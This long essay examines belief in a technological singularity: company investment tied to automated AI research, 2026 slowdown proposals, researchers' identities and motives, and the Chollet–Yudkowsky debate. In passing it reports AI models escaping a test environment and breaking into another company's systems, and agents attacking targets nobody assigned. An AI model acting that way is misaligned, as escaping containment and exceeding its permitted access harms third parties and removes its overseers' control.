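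Large technology companies would probably have put billions into AI even if nobody had ever written about a singularity. In 2012 a neural network built by Geoffrey Hinton and two students won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and within months these companies were bidding for the group because they wanted better products. Believers in the singularity more clearly influenced what the companies set out to build and how early some of them began.

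### Money that rests on the forecast

OpenAI has turned claim 2, that AI can do AI research, into a goal of having an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Managers can use such a date to plan what computers and staff they will need and when, and rivals can use it to judge how fast they have to move.

The expectation is part of Anthropic's case to investors. In October 2026 the company filed its prospectus, the document a firm must publish before selling shares to the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, as the core of the company's business plan, and notes Anthropic's claim that it will lose to its rivals without it. Anthropic also warned, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, that self-improving models could pass hidden flaws to their successors, and that new models could arrive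 too quickly to test. David Hsu, a management professor, told CBS that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI while admitting that capability could outpace safety.

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* lists agreements by Anthropic to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by 2036 and up to $120.5 billion on computing from SpaceXAI by 2029. When all the SpaceXAI capacity is running, it will cost about $3.1 billion a month, more than Anthropic's average monthly revenue of $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026. Mowshowitz puts the company's total commitments for computing at roughly $800 billion.

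Buying the shares does not require belief in a singularity. Anthropic's sales had been growing very fast, and an investor could expect a good return from ordinary software that keeps improving. But contracts of this size make the expectation harder to give up, because a company that has promised to pay for years of computing needs the growth that justified the promise, even if its managers come to doubt the forecast.

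### When the forecast prompts restraint

In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies used the same forecast to argue for a slower pace. Their open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), rests on the companies' belief that they could be close to automating AI research, which might speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, so the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing them all together.

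The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes the letter as a request for the ability to brake if necessary, not for a pause, and reports that the signatories disagreed about using that ability. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis. The letter came a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's systems. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reports that Altman, who five years earlier had written that the coming change was "unstoppable", now also thought the industry might have to pace itself.

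Amodei went further in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He thought the 2023 proposals for a pause had made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He had since changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development in the summer of 2026, and because the agents that attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had gone after targets nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and that governments then seek an agreement with China. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* adds that he wanted to keep advanced chips from China in the meantime, so that the United States would keep its lead during a slowdown.

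Other companies welcomed the least restrictive step. Altman promised to admit independent evaluators as well, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Musk said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Devor, in *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet ‘swarm’ threat*, cites a report that Altman told staff he was open to slowing down but feared competitors would not join in.

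Governments raised the same difficulty. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold back China and protect an American monopoly. Each side treated the other's likely progress as a reason to continue, as Vinge had predicted.

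On 30 November Anthropic slowed down slightly on its own, postponing the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, quotes Amodei calling the delay "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that dozens of technical staff had moved to safety and security work, but that Amodei presented the measures as experiments and did not make them permanent.

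The company will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. In Chalmers's speed explosion, each doubling takes half as long as the last, but a fixed wait in every round would limit how many rounds fit into a year, however fast the design work becomes. The table shows the limit if each round doubles what AI can do and takes no time apart from the wait.

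| Wait in each round | Most rounds in a year | Largest gain in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 26 | about 67 million times |
| 60 days | 6 | 64 times |
| 90 days | 4 | 16 times |

A 14-day wait would rule out the mathematical singularity but allow almost anything short of it. Anthropic's version is even looser, because older models can still be used while the newest one is held back. The Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had compared the September plan to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading the details, he changed the 50 to 85. His objection that the slowdown is too small is sound if self-improvement speeds up sharply soon. At present, people still do much of the work and each generation of models takes months, so two weeks is a small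 delay that mainly tests whether a company can keep such a rule.

So far the forecast has done little to prevent what it predicts. The restraint amounts to weeks of delay, and Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not limit the pace of frontier development on its own, beyond admitting evaluators. The strongest proposal, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban superintelligence permanently, had not become law.

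### Who gains from inevitability

Critics such as O'Sullivan argue that talk of an unstoppable technology helps the people who sell it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) says that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable and that new technologies bend "toward money". Regulation can change what is profitable, and therefore what companies build. He supports slowing down but does not want Amodei to set the pace, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion.

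Warnings can be profitable too. Some readers took the September essay for marketing ahead of the share sale, which raised a record $81 billion. Fisher and Severini quote a similar accusation from the investor Marc Andreessen, who said that executives who warn about AI are seeking regulations that would shut out new competitors. The profit motive can therefore explain both a company's claim that AI is unstoppable and its claim that AI must slow down. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent in a day when it announced its delay. That fits the marketing theory, but investors may also have thought that a more careful company was less likely to cause a disaster.

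A company's sacrifices are better evidence than what its leaders write, and postponing a model is a real sacrifice when rivals are only months behind. Anthropic's lobbying, however, has not matched CEO Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI notes that the company's lobbyists had promoted only one federal bill, which would have overridden some state laws and limited the government's power to block dangerous models. Amodei has since promised to make stronger legislation a priority. Bullock predicts that Anthropic will oppose it, though he said he would love to be wrong. The next serious bill in Congress will be a fair test of Amodei's promise and Bullock's prediction.

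### What money cannot do

Commercial interest can explain why people promote a forecast and why others pay for it, but money cannot make an infeasible technology work. In the 1980s, for example, people promoted forecasts and others paid for them, but the forecast technology did not work.

In 1982 the Japanese government began a ten-year project to build "fifth-generation" computers that would reason and understand ordinary language. The computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned in a 1983 book that the United States could lose its lead in computing. DARPA, the American military research agency, started its own programme that year. It spent about a billion dollars over a decade in pursuit of machine intelligence, according to Alex Roland and Philip Shiman's history *Strategic Computing* (2002). Britain, which had cut its AI research after a damning report in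 1973, also launched a programme.

The forecast had attracted money and competition, but the predicted machines were not built. Much of the work relied on expert systems, programs that applied rules written by specialists. They were expensive to maintain and failed on cases the rules did not cover. The market for the specialized computers that ran them collapsed in 1987, and funders withdrew in what became known as an AI winter. The approach that later succeeded, training large neural networks on huge amounts of data, needed computers and data that nobody had at the time.

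One important difference today is that the current approach already improves when companies spend more on it. But investors have to keep multiplying their spending for the Epoch index to rise at a steady rate, unless better software makes up the difference. If investors lose confidence, progress will slow and their doubts will seem justified, even if the technology would have worked.

Showing that a forecast is self-fulfilling therefore does not show that it is false. Merton's rumour was false when it began, but the bank did fail. Suppose human-level AI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2040 if investors doubt it and a 60 per cent chance if they believe in it. Either figure can be the right forecast, depending on what investors believe. Neither would justify calling the outcome inevitable, because it depends on what people decide to fund. If something makes human-level AI by 2040 impossible,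 the chance is zero whatever investors believe, and their belief only increases the amount of money spent.

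## How the belief becomes part of some researchers' identity

A researcher who stops believing in superintelligence may have to give up a purpose, a circle of friends and a career, whereas an investor can just sell their shares. Some people even name themselves after the singularity. Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance* is by a man who calls himself a "singularitarian" on his business card and hopes that many more people will become comfortable with the word.

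Most of the evidence about how the belief becomes part of a researcher's identity comes from interviews, observation and what believers have written about themselves. It can show what the belief means to particular people, but not how common each attitude is.

### Turning a forecast into a cause

The most explicit account of the singularity as an identity is *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000), which Eliezer Yudkowsky published when he was twenty. An older definition described a singularitarian as someone who advocates the idea that technological progress will cause a singularity. Yudkowsky redefined the word to mean someone who thinks that creating greater-than-human intelligence is desirable and who works to bring it about. His definition is based on the value judgement in claim 6 rather than the forecasts in claims 1 to 4.

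He said openly that he wrote the document to make the community more cohesive and to "solidify commitments by solidifying the concept". He also wrote that the dream of the singularity could be at the centre of a person's self, and that people who imagine a far more intelligent mind start to reshape themselves in its image.

A small community already existed. In March 1999, *LIST: Singularitarians* announced a mailing list where members could pool their time, brains, influence and money. The list excluded debate about the singularity itself, so members would rarely meet an objection there. They could still debate elsewhere, and many campaigns also keep such arguments out of their planning meetings. Yudkowsky's *The Plan to Singularity* (2000) set a target date of 2010.

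Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to stop the singularitarians from becoming a sect. He wrote that their principles were not articles of faith and that people could reject most of them and still be singularitarians. When someone joked that believers should call themselves "Eliezerarians", he replied in the email *Re: Simplify!* (2000) that this was not a cult and that he had no authority over any other singularitarian.

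In the *Principles*, Yudkowsky wrote that people should act in much the same way whichever kind of singularity they expected. He thought someone who expected rapid economic growth to end poverty should divide their efforts in roughly the same way as someone who expected the whole planet to become computers. If so, evidence against one version would give a member little reason to change course, which is a bigger problem for anyone who wants the belief to depend on evidence.

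These documents come from one young writer and the few people around him. Most of today's AI researchers came to the subject later and in other ways.

### What people stand to lose

Jasmine Sun, a writer in San Francisco, has interviewed researchers at the leading AI companies for about an hour each on how they think AI will change the world. She told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, that some were friends and others strangers. Every conversation was off the record, so nobody can check what the researchers said, and she does not say how many she interviewed. Researchers who agree to such a conversation may also differ from those who refuse.

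The most common attitude she met was hope. Many researchers accepted that AI would do harm, but expected it to cure diseases, make people immortal and free them from jobs they dislike. Others felt they were living through a decisive moment. Gonzales (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Quits*, reports that colleagues of Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic that September, described the next year or two as "crunch time for humanity". Researchers who believe this can see their work as extraordinarily important, and it would seem more like ordinary software research if they came to think that AI would develop slowly.

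That sense of urgency could last a researcher's whole career. Kevin Kelly told Gilman in an interview that every point on an exponential curve looks like the moment just before take-off (*Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition*, 2026). A researcher could therefore feel at any point that the decisive years had just begun.

People who hope to live forever would have to face death again if they gave up the forecast. The anthropologist Abou Farman did fieldwork among Americans who pursue immortality through technology, including cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of later revival. His book *On Not Dying* (2020) places them in a secular culture that has lost the promise of an afterlife. But he studied people who had already chosen immortality as a goal, so we can't generalize from them to an engineer who expects an intelligence explosion and has no plans to live forever.

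People who hold the belief also use it to decide which problems matter most. A 10 per cent chance that AI kills all eight billion people amounts to an expected 800 million deaths, more than malaria would cause in a thousand years at its present rate of about 600,000 a year. Even at 0.1 per cent, the expected toll is eight million. Someone can lose much of their confidence in the forecast and still put this risk first, though that also depends on whether anyone's work reduces it. A person who stops putting it first may have to admit that years of effort and donations should have gone elsewhere.

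Shazeda Ahmed, who studies the politics of technology, and colleagues examined how the AI safety community sustains such priorities. According to a summary by CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, they analysed online forums and careers advice, forecasting, safety research and prize competitions. They concluded that building the community and producing knowledge reinforce each other. A student might read Bostrom in a university group, get careers advice from people who share the group's concerns, publish on their forum and enter a competition they judge.

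Most academic fields reproduce themselves this way. Cardiologists, for example, train other cardiologists. This becomes a problem when everyone who judges the work shares a premise that outsiders dispute. Ahmed and her colleagues studied the community's public activities, so their work doesn't show how firmly its members believe in private. They also studied people who fear what AI might do, rather than those who look forward to it.

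*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) provides some evidence of independent thinking inside the community. Its interviewer asked 17 experts to give their own views rather than defer to others, and found more dissent from the standard positions than expected. Seventeen people are too few to represent the field, but their answers show that members do not have to agree on everything.

Researchers who give up the belief may also lose friends, who are harder to replace than a theory. Sun's interviewer described people who live together, read the same books and go to the same parties, and Sun agreed that this separates them from the public. Many of the researchers she knows look forward to a life of leisure on a guaranteed income, and do not realise that most Americans want to work. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers who built their own intellectual world avoided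 academia's problems but may have lost some of its strengths.

Careers give people the most visible reason to keep believing. Sun reports that young people in Silicon Valley half-joke about a "permanent underclass" made up of everyone who owns no part of an AI company when machines take over the work. A doctoral student at Berkeley told Sun that about half her cohort was graduating early to join AI companies. This figure is second-hand, and high salaries would attract graduates even without the idea of an underclass. Sun thinks the idea adds to the attraction because it makes shares in AI companies look like the only protection against the machines those companies are building.

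Holding the belief can also hurt a person's reputation. According to Sun, "doomer", meaning someone who expects AI to end in catastrophe, is the lowest-status label in the start-up world. Journalists mock people who take human extinction seriously, though the same concern can earn respect among technical researchers. The community also does not depend on one source of money. It survived the 2022 collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been one of the community's largest funders.

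Beth Singler studies a wider range of believers. In *Identities, AI, Religion and Hope*, she reflects on ten years of studying religious responses to AI, including people who think that a god already speaks through chatbots. She quotes a Google engineer who told her that today's AI is the worst we will ever have, and she interprets the remark as a belief that history is moving towards a goal. She may be right, but the engineer may only have meant that software companies rarely replace a product with a worse one. Her earlier paper on *Roko's Basilisk* relies partly on forum posts and Reddit threads, which can't represent the many people who read such forums without posting.

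### One forecast, three hopes

People who expect superintelligence do not all want the same thing.

| Group | What they want | How they regard the replacement of people |
|---|---|---|
| People who want to bring the singularity about | Superintelligence soon, so that people can share in the benefits | Usually something to avoid, since they expect people to flourish or merge with machines |
| People who want to prevent disaster | To delay or control superintelligence | A catastrophe |
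| Successionists | A future in which sufficiently advanced machines take over | Acceptable, or good |

Yudkowsky has been close to all of these positions. In the 1990s he reasoned that if true moral values exist, a superintelligence would probably discover them, and if none exist, nothing of value would be lost even if it killed everyone. By the time he wrote the *Principles*, he was no longer sure that a superintelligence would be kind. He hoped that every human being would grow endlessly, but allowed that superintelligences might break people up into spare atoms. In that case, he wrote, perhaps they would be right and we would be wrong.

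Yudkowsky reversed his position in late 2002. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, an essay from 2008, he recalls realising how badly mistaken his 1997 AI proposals were. He had once persuaded another would-be builder of AI to take the dangers seriously, and the man exclaimed that he himself had almost destroyed the world. Yudkowsky considered this reaction a trap, presumably because someone who confesses to nearly destroying the world still sees himself as central to its fate.

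The essay is his own account, written about six years after the event, but it is still good evidence that a person can abandon a plan central to his identity. He changed what he hoped his life's work would achieve, but he kept the work itself and the forecast. He would have lost more if he had given up the forecast too.

Successionists give up the hope that people will stay in charge. Hans Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) presents intelligent machines as humanity's offspring, which will eventually leave their parents behind. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for work on how machines learn from rewards, gave his reasons for expecting this outcome in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that nobody governs humanity as a whole, so nobody can stop AI everywhere. He also argued that researchers will eventually understand intelligence, that they will not stop at the human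 level, and that the most intelligent agents will gain resources and power over time. He suggested that people could take pride in such machines, as they do in their children.

Each step of Sutton's argument is a forecast, so even if every step is right, the argument doesn't show that anyone should welcome the result. The comparison with children is also weak, because healthy parents don't normally expect to lose control of their lives to their children and, unlike parents, most people alive today have had no say in whether to create these successors.

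The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella sets a higher standard. He thinks people should hand over the future only to a "worthy successor", which would have to be conscious and able to keep developing new abilities. Requiring consciousness answers the objection that a universe run by unfeeling machines would contain nothing of value. But researchers have not agreed on a test for machine consciousness, and people could not easily take back control if they judged wrongly.

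Sun has heard milder versions of successionism in private. One man at a conference told her he worried less about what would happen to people than about people, whom he called "the monkeys", still being in charge. Another influential figure was more interested in what AIs would do with one another in a thousand years than in what would happen to humans next year. Sun thinks such views are uncommon, and her interviewer wondered whether the speakers were only trying to impress. We can't tell from anonymous remarks, but Moravec, Sutton and Faggella have all argued their case under their own names.

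People who dread superintelligence often expect it as soon as those who long for it, which is evidence against the theory that people expect the singularity because they want it. Their agreement is still weak evidence for the forecast, because both groups read the same authors and move in the same circles, and because fear, like hope, can distort judgement.

### Jacob Coxon and the test of self-interest

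Jacob Coxon's resignation is a useful test of whether people who work at AI companies believe whatever pays them best, because he gave up money and announced his reasons. He had worked on training AI models at OpenAI and then Anthropic for three years in total, according to Huamani (2026). In early September 2026 he wrote that both companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He said that staff at OpenAI had not taken in how much was at stake, while those at Anthropic understood the risks but believed they had to reach superintelligence before someone less responsible did.

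Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. He pointed out that he no longer had anything to gain by raising the company's valuation. This answers the suspicion that employees describe AI as terrifyingly powerful to make their shares more valuable, though he still had a financial interest through his shares in OpenAI.

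Several of Coxon's colleagues also spoke, though they had more to lose and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, publicly agreed that AI could kill all humans. He put the chance above 10 per cent within a decade and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. Samuel Marks, another research leader, also supported Coxon. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports that the safety researcher Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

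The simple theory that employees play down danger to protect their income cannot explain these statements. The marketing theory fits Hubinger and Marks better than it fits Coxon, but it does not easily explain why an employee would tell prospective investors that the company has no plan for its most important safety problem.

Researchers can be rewarded with respect as well as money. A resignation like Coxon's brings respect in a community that admires people who raise the alarm, and his post received more than 100 million views. He could hardly have expected an audience of that size. Lichtenberg notes that a similar post by Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February, reached about one million people, and one by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024, reached 6.1 million. Coxon was most likely sincere, but a sincere person can still be wrong, and Lichtenberg points out that a warning can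 spread because people see it everywhere, whether or not it is true.

The public also hears from an unrepresentative group of former employees. Researchers who leave because they no longer expect superintelligence have no danger to warn the public about, so if ten others resigned in alarm, we would learn little about what most people conclude after working in these companies.

Marks wrote that the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are. This may be because senior staff know more about the most capable models. But Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they were already worried, and they probably hired people who agreed with them, so the pattern could exist even if nobody learned anything alarming on the job.

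Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with its competitors, but he feared the race would make it do so. He also thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped to justify pushing ahead. Such beliefs about rivals let people continue work they consider dangerous, because they make staying in the job seem like the responsible choice.

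### What sceptics stand to lose

The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence coined the name "Singularians" for believers in the singularity in his essay *Future of AI 5* (2016). He suspects that some people without a religion have not come to terms with the finality of death. He also complains that talk of superintelligence distracts from present problems. For instance, DeepMind had obtained the records of 1.6 million patients from a London hospital trust without anyone asking the patients.

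Lawrence was right to worry about those records. In 2017 the British data regulator ruled that the trust had broken data-protection law. But a problem today does not make a later one less likely. He inferred the believers' motives from reading, reflection and conversations with colleagues, which are not enough to show why other people believe something. He openly describes himself as a non-believer and possibly a contrarian, who once joined a humanist association and disliked how preachy its welcome pack was.

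Sceptics can have careers to protect too. A critic who has spent years explaining why machines cannot reason would have to take back books and lectures if they changed their mind. In journalism, Sun says, colleagues ridicule those who seem to accept the companies' "doomer hype", so a reporter who changes their mind may be ridiculed too. *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (2024) draws on interviews with 75 technologists and finds that ethical work gained authority when it used numbers and automation, while work based on lived experience did not. People whose expertise comes from lived experience have little to gain from a debate about benchmark scores. The interviews were about AI ethics work, though, and did not measure belief in a singularity.

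Professional training can also lead people towards an answer. UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed* presents her view that stories about AI are political artefacts. Tech Policy Press quotes the editors of the journal issue that carried her research, who wrote that shaping how people talk about the AI industry is a form of power. Scholars who learn to ask who benefits from a story will usually find somebody, even when the story is true, and so may wrongly doubt it. Engineers who learn to extrapolate curves may instead trust a forecast that is wrong.

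Singler handles this well by stating her own objections, so readers can take them into account. She dislikes the harm AI does to the environment and avoids language models because companies trained them on authors' work without asking. She also says her position varies from issue to issue.

Political loyalty affects both camps. Sun visited Washington twice in early 2026 to meet opponents of AI from outside the industry and the safety community, such as trade unionists, social conservatives and environmentalists. Most of them saw AI as another case of a rich minority taking control, and their hostility did not depend on what the technology could do. On the right, Marc Andreessen and David Sacks have linked concern about AI safety to "woke" regulation. A voter could reject the forecast because of who makes it, whether billionaires or people who want to regulate them, without considering any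 evidence about AI.

The wish for human abilities to remain special may be the oldest motive for scepticism. Alan Turing suggested in 1950 that people like to believe they are superior to the rest of creation, and that intellectuals may feel this most strongly because they value thinking highly. Experiments that the psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin published in 2023 offer some support. People who had just read about advances in AI gave more weight to distinctively human traits when judging what it means to be human. However, the experiments did not test whether these people also became more doubtful about AI.

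Melanie Mitchell's *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* (2019) recounts how the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter told a group of Google engineers that AI terrified him. He feared that creativity would turn out to be easy to mechanise, which would destroy his sense of what humanity is. In 2023 he said that language models had undermined some of his core beliefs, and that the experience was traumatic. He and Yudkowsky both changed their minds on a matter close to their identity, but they are only two cases.

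Other sceptics reveal their assumptions without setting out to explain them. In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, the interviewer compares Yudkowsky's beliefs with a geneticist's belief in the resurrection of Jesus and finds both preposterous. He concedes that his own assumptions made an earlier interview with Yudkowsky go badly.

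### How little the surveys show

Surveys are only weak evidence of which kinds of people hold this belief. AGI researchers may predict earlier dates because of their work, or because of the views that led them to it. Nolan compares Hubinger's estimate with a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, whose typical respondent gave a 5 per cent chance of human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10 per cent when the question mentioned losing control of AI. The comparison suggests that such worries are not limited to one employer. But Hubinger's estimate covered the next ten years, while the survey question had no time limit, so his view is considerably more alarming than theirs.

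The largest known difference is geographical. In Katja Grace's 2016 survey, respondents from Asia gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task within about 30 years, while those from North America gave the same chance within about 74 years. Culture may contribute to this gap, but the survey had no questions about religion, personality or hopes for the future, so its results cannot show how.

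The role of religion is also poorly understood. Surveys of the World Transhumanist Association found that most members were secular, but this may only reflect who takes an interest in technology. One exception is Lincoln Cannon, a Mormon transhumanist, who told Epstein in *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion* that the resurrection of the dead and the singularity are the same thing to him. Epstein, a humanist chaplain, was looking for religious themes in technology, so his interviews cannot show how common this view is.

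There is even less evidence on personality, and it is mostly anecdotes about unusual individuals. To find out whether an employer changes what people believe, researchers would have to question the same people before they joined an AI company, while they worked there and after they left. They would also have to question rejected applicants.

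## Why sceptical arguments meet resistance

People may resist an argument because of their hopes, friendships or income, but they also reject arguments for being bad. To tell these cases apart, we have to look at the argument and the replies to it. A dispute from 2017 is a good example because the sceptic was a respected engineer, Yudkowsky answered him almost line by line, and other readers recorded their reactions.

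### Chollet's essay and Yudkowsky's reply

François Chollet, who created the widely used deep-learning library Keras, published an essay called "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky responded in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he works.

Chollet argued that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no problem-solving method beats random chance across all possible problems. Suppose a coin has come up heads twice and you have to predict the third toss. If all eight sequences of three tosses are equally likely, heads-heads-heads is as likely as heads-heads-tails, so no method does better than guessing.

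Yudkowsky replied that the theorem gives equal weight to every possible world, and almost all of those worlds have no patterns, whereas ours has many. In a world with patterns, some methods are more general than others. For example, an old rule of Laplace's predicts heads with probability (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2) after *M* heads and *N* tails. It starts at 50 per cent and gives about 67 per cent after 150 heads and 75 tails. The rule can learn the bias of any coin, so it is more general than a rule that always predicts heads with a probability of 73 per cent. But it would never detect that a coin strictly alternates between heads and tails, which a person spots at once. These differences in generality answer Chollet's argument, since an AI only has to outperform people in this universe.

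Chollet also argued that intelligence depends on its situation. Children who grow up without human company do not develop ordinary human abilities, and a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive for long. He concluded that improving the brain alone cannot make a mind arbitrarily intelligent. Yudkowsky accepted that every mind needs some experience, but replied that this does not mean it needs a lot. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program, started with no examples of human play and became far better than any person after playing against itself for three days.

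The logical point is right, but the example, like AlphaZero's success at chess, is limited because few real problems let an AI practise that fast. Chollet's argument is still a reason to expect a slower explosion, though it doesn't prove that one is impossible.

Chollet also argued that if a powerful brain were enough, people with extremely high IQs would have taken over the world. Yudkowsky answered that all human brains are very similar, so the differences between them cannot show what a very different mind could do. Even the cleverest chimpanzee never built a rocket, but that doesn't mean humans can't. This is a good answer, though it leaves open how much a bigger gap in intelligence would achieve.

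Chollet thought that designing a human-level AI takes a whole civilisation, so no single person could do it, and that a single AI could not design its successor either. Yudkowsky replied with the example of a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of players who coordinated online, led by four chess masters. He took this to show that many human brains combine inefficiently. But Kasparov had learned from generations of other people's games, which is close to what Chollet meant. A sympathetic reader, the blogger aqsalose, made a better objection in *Link (+ scattered notes): Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*, noting that Chollet had ruled out only a lone superintelligence that appears from nowhere. A company that runs thousands of AI researchers and gives them the whole scientific literature would be using civilisation's knowledge.

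Chollet's best argument was about science, which he considered the closest thing we have to a self-improving AI. Each discovery helps scientists make others, yet in his view science advances at a steady pace while using more and more resources. He wrote that physics made no more progress between 1950 and 2000 than in the fifty years before. Training takes longer as knowledge grows, and each researcher masters a narrower field. Thorstad later made a similar case in more detail.

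Yudkowsky had a good answer to the part about training, which was that a company can copy a trained AI, while every new person has to start learning from nothing. But he broadly agreed that recent scientific progress looks linear. He blamed human bureaucracies, without offering evidence, and did not expect a single unified agent to have the same trouble. If science slows down because the easy discoveries are gone, a machine would slow down too, and Yudkowsky did not adequately answer this objection.

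Chollet also overstated his case when he wrote that no complex real-world system grows by a constant factor in each period. Yudkowsky refuted this by pointing to the world economy, but his example proves too little, because steady exponential growth is not an explosion. Princeton CITP gives the example of a savings account at 1 per cent interest, which grows exponentially without ever making its owner suddenly rich. In the growth model, steady exponential growth corresponds to an *r* of 1, and claim 3 requires an *r* above 1.

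Chollet also asserted that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky guessed that if AI researchers thought a thousand times faster, progress might speed up only fiftyfold, because they would still have to wait for experiments. So he accepted that bottlenecks matter but disagreed with Chollet about how much. METR's finding that AI has helped to double the pace of progress at Anthropic is evidence against Chollet's assertion, since it suggests that extra thinking helps, but it does not show how large the gains can get.

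Yudkowsky said at the start that he was only judging Chollet's arguments, not making the whole case for an intelligence explosion. A reader who accepts all his replies therefore has fewer reasons to think an explosion is impossible, but hardly any new reason to expect one.

### How other readers reacted

The computer scientist Boaz Barak expected to dislike Chollet's essay because his colleague Scott Aaronson had criticised it, but he agreed with parts of it. He accepted that intelligence alone rarely gives people influence. But he rejected the essay's title and thought scientific progress had been accelerating, because scientists use their discoveries to make better tools. Computer simulations help physicists, for example, and physics helps engineers build computers. Neither Barak's objections nor Yudkowsky's simply followed from which side he was on, since Barak, a sympathetic reader, disputed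 a premise that Yudkowsky, Chollet's opponent, had largely granted.

Reactions in the LessWrong forum thread *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion* were more hostile. The person who posted the essay disagreed with it but had learned from it. One commenter quoted its early paragraphs sarcastically and gave up in the middle, expecting more of the same. Another read on and thought the only valid argument was in the last section, about bottlenecks, which the first commenter had not reached.

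This was careless but not necessarily biased, because the early argument about general intelligence was bad and nobody has time to finish every essay that starts with a bad argument. Sceptics who want believers to consider the argument about bottlenecks should put it first and leave out the theorem.

Chollet complained on Twitter that his essay had met only "braindead arguments and insults", and asked whether this showed that he was right or only what kind of people argue online. The second explanation is better, because bad replies to an argument are not evidence for it. Yudkowsky's reply was neither braindead nor an insult.

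### Good reasons to resist

Believers can reasonably reject an argument that refutes a stronger claim than the one they hold. Chollet attacked the idea of a "brain in jar" whose intelligence could grow regardless of its surroundings, but Yudkowsky said he knew of no major writer on the subject who held it. In 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander made the same complaint about an argument by Steven Pinker. Pinker had claimed that warnings about AI treat intelligence as a single quantity that can be extrapolated to "perfect omniscience", although every intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander answered that he needs only a much simpler claim, that each generation of models is more capable than the last and that one will eventually surpass people.

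Alexander recalled a 2017 parody by Ben Garfinkel and co-authors, which argues that machines can never be bigger than people because some people are tall and thin and others short and fat, so "bigger" has no precise meaning. Yet a cruise ship is obviously bigger than a person. He also cited research in which a single factor explains about 80 per cent of the variation in AI models' benchmark scores. If that is right, models that do well on one kind of test usually do well on others. These points are a good answer to the view that "more intelligent" means nothing when applied to machines, but they do not show that progress will accelerate.

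Some believers have made the strong claims that sceptics attack. In Bostrom's model, for example, intelligence becomes infinite after eighteen months. A believer who promotes a dramatic version of the claim but defends a modest one when questioned cannot fairly complain that critics attack the dramatic one.

A poor record is also a reason to discount a critic. Alexander lists remarks by Pinker from 2019, 2022 and 2023 that doubted how far language models would improve. In 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus pointed out that the models of the day could not add one trophy to two, which GPT-4 could later do. People who heard many such predictions fail were right to give less weight to the next one. But in the 2023 remark, Pinker doubted only that AI would improve "exponentially", so Alexander is partly refuting a stronger claim than the one Pinker made.

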